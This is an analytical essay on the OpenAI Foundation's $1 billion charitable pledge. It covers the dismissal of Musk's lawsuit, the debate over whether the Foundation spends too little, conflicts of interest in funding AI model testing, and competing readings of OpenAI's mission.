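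On 18 May the nine jurors decided unanimously in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. They found that he knew of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026), which cited The New York Times. Musk had testified that he waited because he believed Altman's reassurances over the years, according to IBTimes UK's *Jury Throws Out Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit in Under Two Hours*.

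The jury was only advisory, so the judge made the final decision. She agreed with the jury the same day and dismissed both claims because they were filed too late, Fortune (2026) reported. She had already begun to hear evidence on remedies from an expert who attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times what he gave.

Molo said he would appeal, and the judge suggested he would struggle. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings about what someone knew and when. If Musk won an appeal, he would probably need a second trial, because the first produced no finding on whether OpenAI broke its promises.

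The jury in Musk's lawsuit did not decide whether his gifts to OpenAI had created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI had breached one. It stopped at the first question on the verdict form, which concerned the time limit for suing. It also never reached OpenAI's defense that Musk had "unclean hands" because he tried to hire away its staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* describes a verdict of this kind as "a statement about timing, not purpose". OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, went further than the jury when he called the verdict "substantive" and said the jury had found that Musk's stories were not facts.

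Musk also had a commercial reason to sue. In 2023 he founded xAI, which competes with OpenAI and had raised more than $12 billion by May 2025. xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of inducing a former xAI engineer to steal trade secrets, and another judge dismissed that suit in June 2026, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk's commercial interest is a good reason to distrust his account of his motives, but it doesn't refute the charge about the charity's assets, which Public Citizen and the California petitioners also made without owning a rival company.

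The verdict does not bind the attorneys general, who were not parties to the case. They can still ask a court whether OpenAI has kept to its charitable purpose, but Bonta's November 2026 lawsuit, which concerns OpenAI's safety practices, does not raise that question.

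## How did commentators and critics judge the pledge?

Few people published a detailed verdict on the pledge. News outlets mostly noted that it was much larger than anything the nonprofit had given before. The fullest criticism was David Manheim's *$1 billion is not enough* (2026), posted a day after Taylor's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, where members of that movement debate how to give money away. Manheim argued that the Foundation should be spending tens of billions of dollars a year. Much of the better-known criticism is older than the pledge and concerns the recapitalization or the $40.5 million in community grants of December 2025.

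### Verdicts from before the pledge

The Chronicle of Philanthropy collected several of these earlier judgments in January 2026. Don Howard, head of the James Irvine Foundation, a California funder that supports low-income workers, called the community grants "an embarrassingly small amount of money". The pledge is about 25 times as large as those grants, so his remark does not necessarily apply to it.

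Orson Aguilar, a leader of the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, asked whether the organization was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". He also feared that founders would learn from the deal to use nonprofit status to attract talent and trust, then cash out once their organizations became valuable. A larger grant budget would not resolve either complaint, because both are about who controls the charity's assets.

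Mowshowitz was also judging the exchange of the old profit claim for shares when he wrote of "theft". Whether the Foundation got a fair price in that exchange is a separate question from whether it is spending the proceeds quickly enough.

Mowshowitz and Public Citizen appear to have published no separate judgment of the pledge. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain assessed OpenAI against terms that California and Delaware had set five months before Taylor announced the pledge. Eyes on OpenAI asked Bonta in May 2026 to reopen the recapitalization deal itself.

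### The case in favor

The Next Web described the jump from $7.6 million in grants to $1 billion as "a structural transformation as significant as the commercial restructuring". Bloomberg Law wrote that OpenAI was "dramatically increasing" its philanthropy. Both descriptions are fair, but the nonprofit gave so little in 2024 that almost any budget would have been a large increase. Even a $50 million pledge would have multiplied its grants more than sixfold. The increase shows that the Foundation has become a serious grantmaker, but not that $1 billion is the right amount.

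The people in charge are a better reason for confidence, at least in health. In his previous job, Trefethen looked for neglected problems where each dollar could save or improve the most lives, according to Inside Philanthropy. Desmond-Hellmann, who sits on the board, promoted "precision public health" when she ran the Gates Foundation. She meant using data and technology to improve the health of people whom markets don't serve, which is close to the aim of the OpenAI Foundation's hepatitis C project.

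The Next Web found it notable that effective altruists, who had warned loudly about catastrophic risks from AI, were now helping OpenAI give away its money. Trefethen's background in effective altruism makes it less likely that the health program exists for publicity, because the movement's funders are used to defending their choices with estimates of lives saved.

By contrast, neither Zaremba nor Makanju was an established grantmaker before joining the Foundation. Their programs' grants are also the closest to OpenAI's commercial interests.

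The choice of subjects may be the best argument for the pledge. Open disease data and early warning of new viruses also benefit people who pay nothing for them, so few organizations have enough reason to fund them, and a charity that does can do a lot of good.

In *The third wave of American philanthropy* (May 2026), Nan Ransohoff made a broader case for optimism. She expected hundreds of billions of dollars of AI wealth to become available for charity soon, including the 80 percent of their fortunes that Anthropic's seven co-founders had promised to give away. She put the Foundation's stake at about $220 billion, which is probably too high because it assumes that the Foundation still owned 26 percent of the company. But if she is right about the general scale, the first $1 billion also lets the Foundation make its early mistakes with a small part of its money and lets research groups grow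 before the larger sums arrive.

*Reflections on "third wave" philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* replied more cautiously, calling an estimate of $37 billion to $100 billion in new giving speculative. It warned that donors who want to think big and move fast may overlook people working on inequality through policy and political movements, where change is slow. The Foundation has partly addressed this concern. Its first community grants were unrestricted, so recipients could use them for slow work, but the community fund's two rounds total $100 million, the same amount as the hepatitis C project alone.

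### Is $1 billion too little?

Manheim argues that the Foundation should spend faster in each of three possible futures for OpenAI. If the company keeps growing steadily, its shares will gain value faster than the Foundation gives money away, so the Foundation will mostly accumulate wealth. If OpenAI builds AI that transforms the world, later grants will matter little because the technology will be ending poverty and curing disease. If the AI boom collapses, the Foundation will have missed its chance to sell shares at a high price. He concludes that because OpenAI expects AGI within about five years, the Foundation should provisionally plan to spend everything within a decade.

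This argument is weakest if OpenAI's shares grow steadily. Michael Townsend, a commenter on the post, pointed out that many grantees would rather have $10,000 in six years than $100 today. If the shares rose that fast, he wrote, spending them early could use up "humanity's endowment" before it reached its full value.

Manheim replied that in such a case the Foundation could give away $20 billion a year and lose only about 13 percent of its eventual fortune. That understates the loss, because 13 percent is only the first year's gifts as a share of the starting $150 billion. A hundredfold rise over six years would turn $150 billion into $15 trillion. If the Foundation gave away $20 billion at the start of each year, it would end with about $11.3 trillion, a quarter less. Manheim's broader point still holds, since a charity that struggles to spend $20 billion well would have much more trouble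 with $11 trillion.

A more practical defense of the Foundation is that a new funder can't spend billions well. Tobias Häberli, another commenter, pointed to Coefficient Giving, Trefethen's former employer, which directed just over $4 billion between 2014 and the middle of 2025 and didn't exceed $1 billion in a single year until 2025. He therefore wouldn't call $1 billion in a new foundation's first year conservative.

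Manheim also posted *$1 billion is not enough* on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, where commenters further debated whether larger sums could be spent well. One commenter agreed that $1 billion suggested OpenAI was not serious about its mission, but thought it nearly impossible to give away $10 billion productively. The commenter argued that good data on what a dollar achieves are scarce, and that a funder who can't judge projects also can't judge which experts to hire. Large sums would also attract fraud and weak proposals, which the commenter considered an especially serious danger in AI safety.

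Manheim answered that the Foundation could use other organizations' judgment while it built its own. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, finds programs that save a life for around $5,000, and GiveDirectly sends cash to people in extreme poverty. He estimated that these two could absorb at least $2 billion to $3 billion right away. He suggested that if GiveWell had ten times as much money as it could now use, it might have to accept programs that cost $6,000 per life saved. Even at that price, $10 billion would save about 1.7 million lives. He accepted that some money would be wasted, but thought that keeping waste below 10 percent was far easier than keeping it below 0.1 percent, and that the extra waste was acceptable because delay does so much harm.

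This is a good answer if the Foundation may spend its money on anything that helps people. But its legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and handing out malaria nets has no obvious connection to AI. If grants have to help people use AI or cope with its effects, the Foundation must look for projects in much younger fields. Manheim concedes that AI safety and academic research are harder to fund quickly than global health. The disagreement about the size of the pledge therefore depends partly on what the mission means.

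He also claimed that the Foundation has a legal duty to move faster, but no payout rule supports this because, as Aprill explains, the Foundation remains a public charity.

As a compromise, Häberli proposed that the Foundation publish ambitious targets and perhaps raise its annual spending to 5 percent of its assets by 2028. At the stake's estimated value in November 2026, that would be about $13.5 billion a year, so spending would have to grow almost fourfold in 2027 and again in 2028. Manheim thought the target far too cautious for an organization that expects AGI so soon, though he agreed that ambitious public commitments could be enough. He also said the Foundation would be doing its job if it spent the whole $25 billion within two years. A published schedule would let outsiders distinguish a slow start from a permanently small budget, which they can't do from a single year's figure.

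Häberli questioned whether directors other than Altman believed AGI was close. Manheim replied that if they did not, they were irresponsible to let Altman make ever larger bets on it. Christiano, who has since joined the board, thinks the next few years could be decisive.

Events since March have supported both sides. The Foundation approved $1 billion in eight months, a pace that Coefficient Giving took more than a decade to reach. Lack of capacity was therefore a smaller obstacle than Häberli expected, unless the Foundation chose its grants less carefully. Over about the same period, the Foundation's stake gained roughly $80 billion to $90 billion, and Manheim had predicted that the shares would grow faster than the giving. But the gain also supports Townsend's case, because the stock the Foundation kept grew in value by almost half.

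### The largest charity in the United States

The December 2026 reports that the Foundation was the largest US charity renewed questions about the size of its giving. IT之家 compared the Foundation's $167 billion in assets with the $41 million it gave in 2025 and the $1 billion it had approved since. The $1 billion is a better measure of what the Foundation does with its wealth than the 2025 grants, which equal about one four-thousandth of its assets, because it had owned the shares for only nine weeks when that year ended.

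The Chronicle had already called the Foundation the country's largest nonprofit in January, based on the $130 billion valuation. The tax filing added an official figure. According to the breakdown in EconoTimes, about a sixth of that figure is the value of share rights that may never pay out.

None of the restructuring's leading critics appears to have responded publicly in the first days after the news. In January, however, Howard had warned about a nonprofit of this size that calls itself a foundation but has no obligation to distribute its resources, and Aguilar had said that civil society would have to make sure the money truly benefited society. Both concerns apply more strongly at $167 billion than at $130 billion.

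Taylor had promised "one of the best-resourced philanthropic organizations ever", and the filing shows that he delivered the resources. But even having more assets than any other charity in the country does not guarantee that a charity will do the most good.

### Who else gains from the grants?

Before the pledge, Catherine Bracy, who founded the nonprofit TechEquity, told the Chronicle that the Foundation was "a glorified corporate social responsibility program", whether it spent $50 million or $50 billion. A company usually pays for such programs to improve its reputation, and can cancel them when money is short. The Foundation, however, is a charity that legally owns its shares, so OpenAI Group can't take them back. Bracy's description fits how the Foundation makes decisions better than how it is funded, because nearly all its directors also help run the company.

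Any useful grant improves OpenAI's image, and that alone is no reason to reject it. It matters more whether concern for that image affects which projects the Foundation chooses. Some of its choices suggest that it doesn't, since a funder seeking publicity would be unlikely to pay for the regulatory files of failed drugs or a trial of an old shingles vaccine. Jobs and children's safety are more ambiguous because OpenAI faces heavy criticism on both, but a charity devoted to the effects of AI would have good reason to fund them anyway.

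The grants might also bring OpenAI customers, because a charity that builds its work around ChatGPT may keep paying for it long after the grant ends. When it created the Nonprofit Commission, OpenAI (2025) asked readers to imagine philanthropy "where the currency is not just financial but also foundational", by which it meant its technology. Inside Philanthropy described Makanju's program as more about getting AI tools and training to nonprofits than about writing checks.

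Most of that profit would go to people other than the Foundation. Suppose a $10 million grant teaches nonprofits to use OpenAI's products, and the new business raises the company's value by $20 million. The Foundation, with a 22 percent stake, would gain $4.4 million, less than half of what it spent. Microsoft, employees and other investors would gain the remaining $15.6 million without paying for the grant. The greater danger is therefore that the Foundation will use charitable money to advertise for private shareholders, not that it will enrich itself.

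The Foundation has dealt with this in one program by letting recipients of its latest community grants use any company's AI products or none. It could apply the same rule to its larger programs, including the hepatitis C project. The Nonprofit Commission had asked for a clearer separation between OpenAI's charitable mission and its commercial interests, and applying the rule to every program would be an easy way to provide part of it.

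### Should OpenAI's owner pay people to judge its models?

Taylor plans for the Foundation to support independent testing of AI models. This would be like a drug company's owner paying for trials of the company's drugs, except that no agency like the FDA then has to approve the product.

In late 2025 OpenAI Group offered $2 million for research on AI and mental health while it faced lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide or created harmful delusions, according to an Associated Press story in the Chronicle of Philanthropy. Critics called the program "grantwashing" and argued that small grants could give researchers a conflict of interest and discourage independent work, while leaving the biggest risks unexamined. That money came from the company, but the Foundation's plans for research on young people raise the same objection.

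A funder can influence research without censoring anyone. Suppose ten teams apply for grants and three plan tests that are likely to embarrass OpenAI. If the Foundation chooses the other seven, they can all publish freely, but the public never sees the results of the tests it rejected. Researchers who hope for another grant may also avoid certain questions without being asked to.

In the Foundation's defense, somebody has to pay for this work, and a charity with its own legal purpose is a better source than the company's budget. SecureBio's grant, which leaves it free to publish what it likes, shows that the Foundation can write good terms. The Foundation also gave $450,000 in general support in 2025 to PICO California, a network of faith and community groups, even though PICO belongs to the Eyes on OpenAI coalition. PICO's director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, said the grant put no limits on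 advocacy beyond the usual rules for charities and that PICO would stay active in the coalition.

OpenAI was less tolerant of another member of the coalition, the San Francisco Foundation, which it subpoenaed for internal communications about its organizing and funding. Robert Ross, who had served on OpenAI's Nonprofit Commission, called the subpoenas "distressing". An organization deciding whether to criticize OpenAI would probably remember both the grant to PICO and the subpoena.

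Manheim would avoid the problem by leaving AI alignment research to the company. He thinks the Foundation should insist that OpenAI Group do this work but should not have to pay for it separately. That would save charitable money but reduce independence, because the company would be the only judge of its own models. The Foundation could better solve the problem by giving several years' money to an outside panel that chooses the projects. The panel could then fund the three embarrassing tests without risking its budget.

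### Can grants make up for harm?

Critics also question whether charity can excuse the way its money was made. In *OpenAI Just Became America's Biggest Foundation. Now What?*, Justin Steele (2025), who spent a decade in corporate philanthropy before co-founding Kindora, compared OpenAI with Andrew Carnegie, who built libraries after crushing workers, and John D. Rockefeller, who funded Black colleges with oil wealth. "The libraries still stand. So does the inequality," he wrote. Steele published the essay two days after the recapitalization, but his argument also applies to the pledge.

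But Carnegie's libraries were still worth having, and closing them would not have helped his workers. The same is true of Alzheimer's research. Steele's comparison is a good reason not to treat the grants as evidence that OpenAI's products are harmless, but not a reason to stop the grants.

The health grants also don't compensate people whom AI may have harmed. Curing a hepatitis C patient in Alabama does nothing for a family that blames ChatGPT for a suicide, or for people affected by the other problems Beaty mentions, including higher electricity bills near data centers and the use of AI in war. The Foundation's jobs program comes closest to doing so, because wage-loss insurance would pay workers displaced by AI. No payment could make up for the loss of control over AI that Christiano fears.

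The size of OpenAI's business makes it difficult for the pledge to offset harm from its products. ChatGPT had more than 500 million users in the spring of 2025, so $1 billion is less than $2 per user. If ChatGPT harmed its users by an average of $10 each, the total would be more than $5 billion, or more than five times the pledge. If it instead benefited them by the same amount, the product would have done more than five times as much good as the grants.

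### Two readings of the mission

Brian Mittendorf told the Associated Press in March 2026 that people should look at the product as well as the money. On the money, he asked, "Is the immense value creation being used to further a charitable objective?" He considered the question about the product equally important. An ordinary charity with a large endowment would face only the question about money, but the Foundation also has to answer for the product because it controls the company that makes it.

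People who emphasize only one of the two questions have very different ideas of the mission depending on which, though Mittendorf did not say that either should replace the other.

On the grants reading, OpenAI fulfills its mission by earning money from AI and spending it for the public. This depends on the assumptions that people benefit from AGI if they receive what its profits pay for, even if they never use AGI themselves, that the Foundation will spend enough, and that the business does less harm than the grants do good. OpenAI appealed to this idea in 2025, when it described a philanthropy that could do more as its affiliated company became more valuable.

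A safe and useful AGI could still leave most of its profits with a few investors, and a charity that owns a fifth of the company can move some of that wealth to people who own no shares. That is a strong reason to make grants, but the mission is to ensure that AGI itself benefits humanity. If donating profits were enough, a tobacco company could claim to serve public health by giving a quarter of its shares to a cancer charity. The Foundation would also have no reason to control OpenAI, since it could make the same grants as a passive shareholder. OpenAI proposed almost exactly that arrangement in December 2024, in a plan it later abandoned.

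The mission's aim of benefiting "all of humanity" is also difficult to meet through grants. The community fund's latest recipients are all in the United States, and the hepatitis C project covers four states. Open scientific data can help people anywhere, but if the foundation relied on grants alone to fulfill the mission, it would need to spend much more of its money abroad.

On the **product reading**, OpenAI can fulfill its mission only through the way it builds and releases AI. This view rests on the belief that AGI will affect people far more than any grant budget, and that OpenAI's decisions can change how AGI turns out. It also treats control of OpenAI Group as the Foundation's scarcest asset, because other donors can pay for Alzheimer's research but none of them can appoint the company's directors or stop it from releasing a dangerous model.

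The main weakness of this reading is that OpenAI has competitors. If it delays a model and a competitor releases a similar one a month later, the delay may do little except drive customers away from OpenAI. Supporters can reply that a leading company's caution influences laws and industry standards, but it is hard to prove how much. The reading can also be too generous to OpenAI. If a good product fulfills the mission, the company can describe every new ChatGPT subscription as charitable work. Its 2024 tax return already listed its products among the nonprofit's accomplishments.

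The columnist Parmy Olson (2026) wrote in April, in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, that the nonprofit board's new members were "putting the company under more pressure to deliver investor returns". This pressure is good news on the grants reading, because a more valuable company can pay for more grants, but worrying on the product reading, because the directors who should put safety ahead of profit are pressing for profit.

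Taylor's account in March lies between the two. He counts grants as part of the mission, alongside building AI, but does not claim that grants alone are enough. The table compares how the three views would treat different decisions.

| Decision | Grants reading | Product reading | Taylor's March account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell shares to buy malaria nets | Serves the mission | Good, but outside the mission | Unclear, since AI plays no part |
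| Pay for AI research on Alzheimer's | Serves the mission | Good, but outside the mission | Serves the mission |
| Offer ChatGPT free of charge | Helps only if it leads to profits | Serves the mission if the product is safe | Serves the mission through the company |
| Pay outsiders to test AI models | Serves the mission | Serves it if developers act on the results | Serves the mission |
| Delay an unsafe model | Helps only if it protects future profits | Serves the mission | Not discussed |

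Taylor's middle position is more plausible than either extreme, because people need both safe AI and a share of what it produces. Its weakness, shown in the last row, is that a mission with two parts needs a rule for conflicts between them, and California's agreement provides one only for safety decisions.

The Foundation could best combine its money with its control by funding model testing. Other funders can pay for a test that finds a dangerous flaw, but then they can only publish the result and hope the developer responds. The Foundation could pay for the same test and, if the result were bad enough, have its Safety and Security Committee stop OpenAI from releasing the model.
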